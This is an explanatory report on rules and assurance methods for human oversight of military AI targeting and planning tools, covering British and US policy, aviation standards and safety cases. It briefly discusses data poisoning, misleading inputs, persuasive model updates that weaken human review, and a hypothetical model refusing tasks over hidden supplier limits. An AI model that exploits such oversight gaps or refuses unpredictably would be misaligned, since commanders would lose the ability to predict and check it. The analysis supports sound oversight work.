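The department wants a system to advance on the human and technology scales at a similar pace. This could be especially useful for AI. A commercial language model might already summarise documents reliably enough for millions of people, so a supplier could give it a high technology level. But if no staff officer has ever tried to find errors in its summaries of enemy positions, its human readiness for that task is low. A programme manager who had seen only an impressive demonstration could see the problem by comparing the two levels.

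However, the number doesn't measure how much control people have. A high level means that a project has completed certain work and met its own requirements, which may be weak. If Heron's buyer allowed officers to accept 20% of serious errors, Heron could in principle reach the same level as a tool with a 5% limit. Ease of use can also be a misleading sign of control. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who leads human systems integration for the US Army's fire-support command software, said simpler systems let soldiers concentrate on their jobs instead of memorising buttons. That is useful, but a very easy "accept" button may also make it easier to approve a recommendation without reading it.

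Level 9 includes monitoring in operations, so the scale can help a project notice that a model has got worse. It is less clear how the level should then change. Suppose Heron reaches level 9 with a model that makes serious errors in 10% of its recommendations, and officers accept 4% of those errors, or four per 1,000 recommendations. An update halves the model's error rate to 5%, but its explanations are now so persuasive that officers accept 12% of the errors, or six per 1,000 recommendations. Tests of the model alone would show a large improvement, even though the human check had fallen below the required standard.

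The department's announcement gives no rule for lowering a system's level after such an update. A programme could make its own, for example by returning Heron to level 6 until representative users have repeated the tests. If the supplier updated the model every week, this rule would keep Heron at level 6 permanently, so the programme would also need a way to tell small changes from large ones. A practical alternative would be to assign the level to one version of the model for one use. A level 9 rating would then not cover next month's version, or the same version in a different headquarters.

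The announcement says programmes "can" apply the scale within their existing engineering processes, but it also leaves open how far they must do so. A supplier would be bound only if a contract or another directive required a particular level.

Britain already had a similar nine-step scale, the System Readiness Levels, which include a separate assessment of HFI, from understanding the human issues in the user's requirements to managing them in service. At the last step, the ministry expects HFI evaluation to continue after the system enters service, to find shortfalls and consider design changes. Like the American scale, the levels were designed mainly to follow a project towards completion, but a frequently updated model may never be complete in that sense.

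### The comparison with civil aviation

Civil aviation has gone further in writing requirements specifically for AI. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, contains 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Its premise is that most existing human factors assurance methods were not made for AI or for close human-AI teamwork.

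Aviation already has human factors rules for cockpits and an assessment process for air traffic control. These developed over decades from pilots' and controllers' experience, research, and accident investigations. The paper argues that AI is changing too quickly for the industry to keep learning this way. It gives the example of glass cockpits, in which screens replaced many of the dials. When these were first introduced, a spate of accidents followed in which automation played a part.

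The requirements use six categories of AI from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the lowest, machine learning supports a person, and in the highest, the AI runs everything and nobody can intervene. The paper places the most important boundary in the middle, between an agent that completes tasks when an operator asks and one that can take the initiative and negotiate with the people it works with. Heron would probably belong in a lower category if it only made recommendations. If the commander let it order second looks by drone, it would be closer to an agent that takes the initiative, and the project would need to reconsider what its officers have to know and do. Military human factors standards would benefit from a similar scale, which would help buyers decide which requirements to keep when tailoring.

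The project behind the paper, HAIKU, applied the requirements to three prototypes. One directs a pilot's attention to the right instruments after a startling event, which may disrupt the pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. Another helps a crew choose a different airport in bad weather, taking account of fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The third carries out repetitive tasks for a controller in a remote tower, who can veto its actions. The requirements worked for designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and the design teams found the approach acceptable.

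This is encouraging evidence that designers can use the requirements. The test was whether the requirements gave the project teams convincing new design ideas, so it doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer. All three prototypes were at a fairly early stage. The requirements are research guidance, whereas EASA, a regulator, has issued its own advance guidance on human-AI teaming. HAIKU's scope is wider than a regulator's because it includes staff competence and well-being, which can affect whether people notice an AI system's errors. A military headquarters would have good reason to copy this scope, since exhausted officers on a night shift are likely to be poor reviewers however good the display is.

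Other parts would need more work before a military could use them. Air traffic controllers deal mostly with cooperative aircraft, while an enemy will try to deceive both the launcher detector and the analyst. The paper also excludes generative AI, including large language models, on the grounds that EU law currently bars it from safety-critical systems. That restriction generally doesn't apply to militaries, which are already experimenting with language models for planning. A ministry could probably adapt many of the aviation requirements for a launcher detector, but it would have to develop its own for a model that drafts courses of action.

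## How do allied governments set their own rules for human oversight?

National rules on human oversight can be compared by what a person must be able to do, who approves a system, what happens when the AI belongs to an ally, and what changed in 2025 and 2026. Britain has published a position on each. The United States has detailed rules for weapons but less detailed ones for command software. In June 2026 the president ordered a new version of the main American directive by early September, but none had appeared publicly by early December.

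### Britain: control that depends on context

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, binds the ministry's staff at every stage of a system's life. Its examples of software in scope include object detection, machine learning in command and control, and tools that develop courses of action. It would therefore apply to the launcher detector and Heron. It excludes common office software only where the resulting material carries little risk. A staff officer's use of an office assistant to tidy a leave roster would fall outside the directive, but using it to summarise the night's reports of enemy movements would probably bring it into scope.

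British policy is based on meaningful human control, "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". For each agreed use, a project must state where people are involved and who is accountable, though a person need not approve every output. If the use changes, the project must re-examine both the involvement and the accountability. For example, the original statement would no longer be enough if the headquarters began using Heron to plan an attack across the river instead of the defence of the crossing.

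The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and project teams could probably make most concepts acceptable by changing the system or the organisation around it. This suits decision support, because headquarters may differ in how well they supervise the same ranking tool. But JSP 936 sets no minimum review time, so an officer given 90 seconds to review each target cannot appeal to one.

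The firmest requirements concern design. Every project must follow a recognised human-centred design approach, identify the users, write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in developing and testing the system. This includes testing after software updates and after developers retrain the AI, which the older British human factors standards do not specifically cover.

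Projects must also analyse how they allocate functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis has to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, so that there is no "accountability gap". If Heron may order second looks by drone at night but only recommend them by day, its team has to analyse both arrangements.

Two smaller provisions of JSP 936 matter in a headquarters. Documents and images made with AI must be labelled as such, and where AI gives an operator advice, the project should identify other sources of the same information. Other sources are probably more useful than a label to the officer reviewing a strike, because she can check the advice against them instead of just being careful. However, only the label is compulsory, because JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice.

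Even the compulsory requirements are somewhat flexible. The ministry's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot comply has to assess and manage the added risk.

### Who approves a British system

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact and determines who approves the use:

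| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation concerned, which can delegate the decision |

Software can therefore come before ministers even if its budget is too small to bring it to their attention. The ministry also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", or the use of physical force, and to novel or contentious applications. It is unclear whether Heron would count as AI in kinetic effects, since it recommends strikes but does not carry them out.

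The ratings can understate risk because they assume that safeguards work. The level of approval should follow the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose Heron's team rates the risk of a mistaken strike as severe without a human check and moderate with one. The project then stays within the service and never reaches the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, who might have objected. If the reviewing officers actually accept eight out of ten errors, the moderate rating was too low and the project should have gone to the more senior official. A team could avoid this by leaving the human check out of the rating until a trial with planted errors has shown that it works.

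JSP 936 is stricter than NATO about stopping a system. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the ministry must safely halt development or deployment until it can manage the risk. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. NATO's governability principle requires only that people be able to disengage or deactivate such a system.

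### Senior officers and annual statements

Each major UK defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The first public summary of these statements, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office.

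RAISOs make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures, training and ways to escalate a problem. They do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring individual ones. The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". An annual statement could therefore accurately report that the Army has a process for checking human oversight, even if nobody has measured how many false detections its analysts catch.

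The ministry judged its implementation to be at a "formative stage" and was working to close gaps in skills, data management and governance. Just over half of the organisations, perhaps somewhat more, had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. In some cases, technical experts supported the RAISO alongside their main jobs. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but the evidence for this is modest because it comes from the organisations' own statements.

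One of the report's more promising ideas is to appoint working-level responsible AI officers in units, much like safety officers, with a clear route to the RAISO. They would spread new guidance and report incidents. For example, an analyst who noticed that colleagues had stopped opening the imagery could tell the officer in her unit.

Much of the detailed British guidance is not public. The second part of JSP 936 is an ethical risk assessment toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, lists it as unavailable to general readers, so outsiders cannot check how the ministry tells a major risk from a moderate one. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question primer in the toolkit and a growing library of cases that shows which concerns arose and what project teams did about them.

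According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK Ministry of Defence tells suppliers that a model card, a short document describing a trained model, does not give enough information about risk. They also need system cards, which cover the deployed system and its environment. This is the right emphasis for human oversight, because even a very accurate model can be part of a system in which one tired officer reviews everything. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026, but no newer version had appeared publicly by early December.

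### The United States: judgment over the use of force

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

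Commanders can exercise judgment without approving each attack. The directive requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require manual control of the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For example, a commander who activates a weapon over a stretch of empty sea for one hour may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual targets.

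A defence official gave a stricter account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If this means that a person approves each engagement, it goes further than the directive. The department could field a weapon without such approval and still comply with the directive, so the official's statement does not guarantee that approval.

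A US Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 covers notifying Congress of these waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Because the act is law, the department cannot remove the notification duty by rewriting its directive.

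### How far the directive reaches into a headquarters

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which leaves out most headquarters software. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying targets, cueing them to an operator and ranking them, provided that the operator decides what to engage. The directive therefore probably applies to the launcher detector if it is part of a missile battery's fire-control system, but probably not if it runs in the headquarters' imagery tool and an officer telephones the battery. Even when it applies, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review.

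CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", which connects finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would deal with the arbitrary difference between the two detectors, but someone would have to decide where the weapon begins. It might include the fusion software that puts the launcher on the map, or the language model that adds it to the morning summary, and senior officials could not review every update to all of these. Just Security favours tightening the existing definitions over replacing them, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. A separate rule for software that nominates or ranks targets would probably be easier to apply than a much wider definition of a weapon.

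Other American rules do cover command software. Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, requires programme managers to plan for human systems integration (HSI). However, they can easily neglect this duty if nobody checks the result before the project moves on. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the department's software acquisition process on a scenario involving AI for targeting. It found plenty of high-level guidance on responsible AI, but no document dedicated to human oversight and no fixed check before development begins that such oversight is technically possible.

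The guidance is also weaker than an instruction. In 2021 the department issued a memo setting out six responsible-AI tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

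Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. A more general problem is that the department's responsible-AI division is understaffed. It had authority to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. With three people, the division could not closely examine 300 projects even if the tenets were compulsory.

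The department already has a binding rule on human review for programmers who use AI to write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction, which has been in force since 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, and the project must record which models and versions it used. If AI rewrote the part of Heron that checks for nearby civilians, someone would have to review and approve the code, but the instruction does not require an officer to do the same for the plans that Heron then produces.

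### The changes of 2026

On 9 January 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force. The new policy requires suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order also implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

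On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of a Washington Post report, noted that no new version had appeared by the end of September, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

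The memorandum gives some support to human control by requiring AI to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also keeps commanders responsible for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and the law. Unlike NATO's HFM-330 researchers, the White House does not address whether the person has enough time or understanding to take corrective action.

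A provision aimed at suppliers could be more useful in practice. It requires that no company be able to disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision is meant to keep suppliers from interfering with operations, but it would also stop a supplier from quietly replacing Heron's model a week after officers had finished trials with the old one. Whether anyone repeated the trials would depend on the officials who approved the change.

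According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons at the end of a Geneva session on 4 September. One provision called for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. The draft was advisory, and governments sometimes follow practices at home that they do not want in an international text. Still, the removal suggests that the revised US directive is less likely to explicitly require such a check.

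### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy led to a legal fight over whether a supplier may impose its own limits. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the department. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the company wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude AI models in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. The department refused to accept limits from a private contractor. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage.

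Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. In its lawsuit of 9 March, the company alleged that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety and given it no chance to contest the designation. The government answered that it made the designation because the company refused contract terms, not because of its opinions. It also argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the department unsure how it could use Claude, and that they could disable military systems during operations.

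Two courts have reached different results on different legal grounds. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March, remarking that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. In August she ruled the designation "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

The second case, in Washington, concerned a separate designation under another rule. On 25 September, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but judged it on its conduct. It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would block functions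 the contract allowed. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither court decided how much human control military AI needs, but the dispute bears on the question. The department's worry about reliability in operations is fair. If Heron might refuse to plan a strike because of a restriction its users have never seen, they cannot predict its behaviour and may discover the problem too late to plan by hand. Stating the limit clearly in the contract and testing it before deployment would reduce this risk, but the department would still object to a company setting military policy.

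Anthropic's position also has merit, because a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a limit set by the developer still applies when the buyer is in a hurry. Without such limits, restrictions on the use of a model come from law and from the department's own rules, some of which the department can waive or rewrite. The content of the revised Directive 3000.09 would then matter more.

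The disputed safeguards would not have settled how people supervise AI in a headquarters. According to RTVI's account of the Washington Post report, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about 40 an hour. If people decided on each strike, the chatbot was supporting decisions and was not an autonomous weapon, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have allowed this use. Whether the reviewers had enough time depends on how many shared the work, and the account does not give that number.

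Britain could face a similar dispute. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits, fast procurement and operational need can conflict under ordinary commercial terms. A British project would do well to specify in the contract what the model will refuse to do and who may change those limits.

### Australia, France and the Netherlands

Australia works closely with both countries and must work with their different wordings. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. It offers five draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any. Australia told United Nations experts in 2019 that it controls weapons through successive layers, including design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and evaluation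 after use. These layers resemble HFM-330's lifecycle, but a watch officer also needs to know what to do when a detection has a low score and no second source.

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act without any human supervision or change their own rules. In a 2021 opinion, the armed forces ministry's ethics committee accepted partially autonomous ones, to which commanders may assign tasks within set limits, but wanted safeguards to prevent commanders from giving up their duty to assess the situation. Although the opinion is about weapons, that duty is also relevant to command software, because a commander who simply accepts an AI summary has arguably handed over much of the assessment.

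The Netherlands has long held that weapons must remain under meaningful human control. In 2015, two Dutch government advisory bodies placed this control in a "wider loop", in which people set objectives, select targets and choose weapons before an autonomous weapon is activated. This idea is persuasive when people do that work themselves. But when AI software proposes the targets and recommends the weapons, the human control that was supposed to justify the autonomous weapon may depend on a hurried review of another machine's output.

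Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A supplier that sells a planning tool to both armies and civilian rescue services must still comply with the Act for the civilian product. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk civilian systems to let human overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. The Act is more explicit about what human overseers need in some civilian settings than NATO's principles are for targeting. A defence ministry could copy Article 14 into a contract, but the Act does not require it to.

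### One launcher and two sets of rules

Britain and the United States differ most clearly over command software that belongs to an ally:

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What people must be able to do | Remain in control of a system's effects, through involvement suited to each use | Exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, where the system is a weapon |
| Who approves | Officials at a level set by the ethical risk rating | Senior officials for most autonomous weapons; ordinary acquisition managers for command software |
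| An ally's AI | A RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy | No equivalent check for command software in Directive 3000.09 |
| Changes in 2025 and 2026 | First public report on RAISO statements; more guidance for suppliers | "Any lawful use" policy; rewrite of Directive 3000.09 ordered |

A RAISO or a delegate must check an ally's AI before British forces use it. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with an ally. The RAISO should then be satisfied "as far as possible" that the ally will use it in line with British policy. Britain cannot supervise an ally's headquarters, so the weaker wording is understandable, but it means that British-made AI may end up under looser human control abroad than at home.

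Suppose American and British officers share the targeting cell at the river crossing, and the launcher detector is American. Shortly after two in the morning, the detector marks a vehicle in the tree line. An American analyst opens the image, agrees that the vehicle is a launcher and nominates it as a target. The nearest available guns belong to a British battery.

Under the American rules, the cell can proceed to the legal assessment and the decision to strike. The detector is part of a headquarters tool, so it is probably not a weapon system, and a person has selected the target in any case. No senior official needed to review the software first.

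A British officer should not use the detector unless someone has checked it against JSP 936. JSP 936 treats AI outputs as a form of shared AI, so this rule arguably covers a single detection as well as the software that produced it. The officer could not do the check at two in the morning, because it includes a statement of AI ethics assurance, which needs evidence from the American project. That project may never have tested how well analysts catch the detector's mistakes.

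The directive is better read as covering AI detections that a foreign officer has already accepted, at least when they lead directly to British fire. Otherwise Britain could avoid its own check whenever a foreign officer had clicked "accept" first, however briefly that officer had looked. A British commander might object that the battery is acting on an American officer's judgment, not on AI. Allies have always exchanged intelligence without inspecting each other's methods, and a rule that covered every report processed by American software could bring the headquarters to a halt.

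The cell could give the target to an American battery, which may take longer to reach it, or send a British drone to identify the vehicle independently. The best solution would be for Britain to examine the detector before the operation and agree with the Americans which changes they must report. NSPM-11 requires a supplier to obtain the American government's approval for a material change, but it does not require anyone to tell Britain.

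All of this assumes that the British officer knows AI was involved. JSP 936 requires labels on British products made with AI, but it cannot require an American analyst to add them. If the launcher appears on the shared map as an ordinary symbol, the officer has no reason to ask whether anyone has checked the detector.

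## How is the evidence assembled to approve a system for use?

A British official checking the American launcher detector would receive test scores, training records, a legal opinion and a security permit, possibly for different versions of the software. Typically, the developers test the model, a separate team verifies it, and serving officers try the whole system. Reviewers then examine safety, legality, security and ethics. A senior official uses this evidence to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, often setting conditions on where and how a headquarters may use the system.

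An assurance case connects the evidence to the approval decision. The best-known kind is the safety case, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as evidence plus a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulators of nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. The argument is valid only under its stated assumptions and in its stated context, so a case for Heron at the river crossing does not cover Heron anywhere else.

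### An assurance case for Heron

The top claim might be that version 3 of Heron is acceptable for planning the defence of the crossing for the next 90 days, with two trained officers reviewing up to 12 recommendations an hour. Four sub-claims support it. As before, the figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model: at most 10% of recommendations contain a serious error | Results on scenarios the developers never saw, including decoys and lost sensor feeds | The enemy may try a deception that no scenario included |
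| Interface: officers can find what they need to spot an error | Timed trials with serving officers | The trials used large screens, but the night shift uses laptops |
| Trained user: officers accept fewer than 5% of serious errors | Planted errors, spread over officers and shifts | The officers knew they were in a trial |
| Command procedure: later checks catch what officers miss, and the staff can plan without Heron | Exercises with the commander and a legal adviser, including a sudden shutdown | The legal adviser uses the same map as the officers |

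Heron could be unacceptable even if all the percentages are correct. At 12 recommendations an hour, it makes 288 a day, of which about 29 may contain a serious error. If officers accept 5% of those, they accept one or two bad recommendations a day, or about ten a week. The case therefore depends heavily on the command procedure. The doubt there is also the most worrying, because a false launcher on the shared map would mislead the legal adviser as well as the officer. The project could require confirmation, before any strike, from a source that Heron didn't use, and it should state in the top claim how many bad decisions the headquarters will tolerate.

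Each doubt needs an answer. The team could repeat the interface trial on laptops or ban laptops from the night shift. It can't rule out a new deception, so the approving official has to accept that risk knowingly or refuse approval. A list of doubts also makes it harder for a team to collect only favourable evidence. Teams can save effort by reusing an argument from an earlier case, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if the argument doesn't fit the new system. For example, an argument that worked for a tool that plans fuel deliveries may assume that mistakes are easy to reverse.

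### Evidence for learned behaviour

Engineers cannot trace the launcher detector's learned behaviour to particular lines of code, so part of the usual evidence is missing. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 describes the chain that normally provides this evidence, from high-level requirements (what a program must do) to low-level requirements (how it will do it), and then to code and tests.

With machine learning, the chain of requirements often breaks at the low level, because nobody writes down how to recognise a launcher, for example. The ministry instead requires the project to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Data sets, operating limits and performance targets largely take the place of low-level requirements.

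The ministry wants the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Launchers are rare, so developers may add extra images of them to help the model learn, but a balanced test can overstate how reliable the model's reports will be in use. Suppose the detector finds 90% of launchers and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers. In a test with 500 of each, it reports 460 launchers, of which 450 (98%) are real. In a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it reports 29 launchers, of which nine (31%) are real. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but an official who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the share of correct reports that analysts will receive.

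A model's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the conditions developers designed it for. They can restrict the area, the time or the functions. Testers must cover the edges of these limits and show that the system behaves safely beyond them, and the headquarters must monitor whether the system is still within them. An analyst will notice snow, but is much more likely to miss a new type of farm trailer that resembles a launcher.

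Performance targets set how well the model must perform within those limits, and the greater the risk of failure, the more confident testers must be in the result. Where AI replaces people, the ministry allows a project to argue that the AI is no riskier than they were. This is fair, since human planners also make mistakes, but the comparison should account for the number of decisions. If Heron has the same error rate as the planners but makes four times as many recommendations, the headquarters has four times as many errors to catch.

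The ministry recognises that this evidence is weaker than a complete chain. It calls the risk that comes from the assurance process itself "assurance risk", which can arise, for example, because the requirements are imprecise or the system's behaviour is unpredictable. Where this risk is too high, a project must not use AI. The ministry sets no general threshold, so the people approving the system have to judge whether the risk is too high.

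### What AMLAS covers

The University of York's method for organising this evidence is called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process and a set of reusable argument patterns for a single machine-learning component. For the launcher detector, the six stages would be:

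1. Define the scope, including the detector's role, its environment and the safety requirements of the larger system.
2. Translate those into requirements for the model, such as the share of civilian vehicles it may mislabel.
3. Specify the data for training, validation and testing, and check that the data meet the specification.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify it on inputs that were not in the training data.
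6. Check that it still meets the safety requirements once installed in the operational system.

The stages can repeat. If verification shows that the detector misses launchers under camouflage nets, the team may have to revise the requirements and collect more images. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a road-sign detector might miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or identify a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. A launcher detector can fail in similar ways, and each type of failure needs its own requirement because an overall accuracy score would combine them.

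The method takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, notes that the AMLAS process produces 34 items of evidence. AMLAS covers the human only indirectly. The team can record in the first stage that an analyst reviews every detection, but the later stages concentrate on the model. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS always bases safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. A project could complete all six stages without finding out whether its analysts accept every detection.

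York's guidance for whole systems is better suited to including the analyst. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published the current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, in July. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, Hawkins said that assurance must include the interactions between actors in the system's environment. A headquarters would still need its own trials of workload and reliance, because SACE is designed for autonomous systems rather than systems that give recommendations to staff officers.

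AMLAS is also limited mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn through trial and reward, using a simulated vehicle as the example. If Heron's supplier built it on a language model, the project team could use the six stages but would have to write much of the argument themselves.

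### Who must be independent of whom

Developers who know the test questions can unintentionally produce a model that passes the test but isn't much use elsewhere. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and gives the verification data to a separate team. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, also requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that the developers never see.

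Under the manual, a "trusted agent" helps develop and maintain the test data. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint this agent together. Since the manager wants the programme to succeed, it would be safer for the agent to answer only to the test organisations.

Trials with people need similar separation. The officers who test Heron should not have helped design it, and the supplier should not choose the planted errors. The official who accepts the risk should not be responsible for meeting the delivery date. For large or ethically risky projects, British policy recommends an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism. The ethics manager may also hold another post, such as safety manager, if the project can show that the person is competent and independent.

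Independent testers need access to the developers' training data, models and training methods, and the American manual tells test organisations to help write contracts that provide it. Without this access, testers can measure how often the detector fails but may not find out why, or whether the test images resemble the training images too closely.

### What each review can miss

| Review | Main question | What it can miss |
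|---|---|---|
| Safety | What could cause harm, how likely and severe is it, and has the project reduced the risk enough? | A human safeguard that rarely works |
| Legal | Would the law prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances? | Planning software that nobody classifies as a weapon |
| Security accreditation | Can the system run on this network at an acceptable security risk? | Bad advice from a secure system |
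| Operational testing | Can representative users carry out the mission with it in realistic conditions? | Rare errors and the effects of later updates |
| Ethical risk review | Whom could the system affect, and do the benefits justify the harm? | Controls that work only on paper |

In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056 sets safety management requirements and defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. The American counterpart, MIL-STD-882, assesses risk by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Its 2012 revision also classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard. Software that acts by itself generally needs more rigorous analysis and testing than software that only informs an operator. Heron could therefore get less rigorous analysis and testing because of a human check that barely works, unless trials have first shown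 that officers catch errors. The British ethical risk ratings have the same problem.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. A review would probably cover a launcher detector built into a missile battery, but it might not cover Heron unless the state treated planning software as a means or method of warfare. Because a review considers a system's expected use, even a thorough one can't replace the legal assessment of each strike. Lawyers also need the test results, because a detector that mislabels 2% of civilian vehicles may be acceptable with a second source but very hard to defend without one.

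Security reviews of AI systems have to address more than leaks and intrusions. The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to cover data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data, and misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. Reviewers can check who had access to the training images, but they need a test to find out whether the system would mistake a launcher under a painted tarpaulin for a bus.

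Operational testing is the only one of these reviews that routinely puts the system in front of its users. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, explains that this testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The other reviewers often rely on assumptions about the officer using the system. Safety engineers may count her as a safeguard, lawyers may expect her to exercise judgment, and an ethical risk rating is based on the assumption that her check works as intended. These reviewers should see the results of a trial with real users before they finish, even though such trials tend to come late in a project.

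### When a change reopens approval

An assurance case can help a project decide what to retest. If the supplier rearranges Heron's screen, only the claims about the interface and the user are in doubt. Retraining the model puts the claim about the model in doubt, and probably the claim about the user too, because officers may have learned to look for errors that the old version made. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after such an update, since a model can lose abilities. Replacing the model should reopen every claim.

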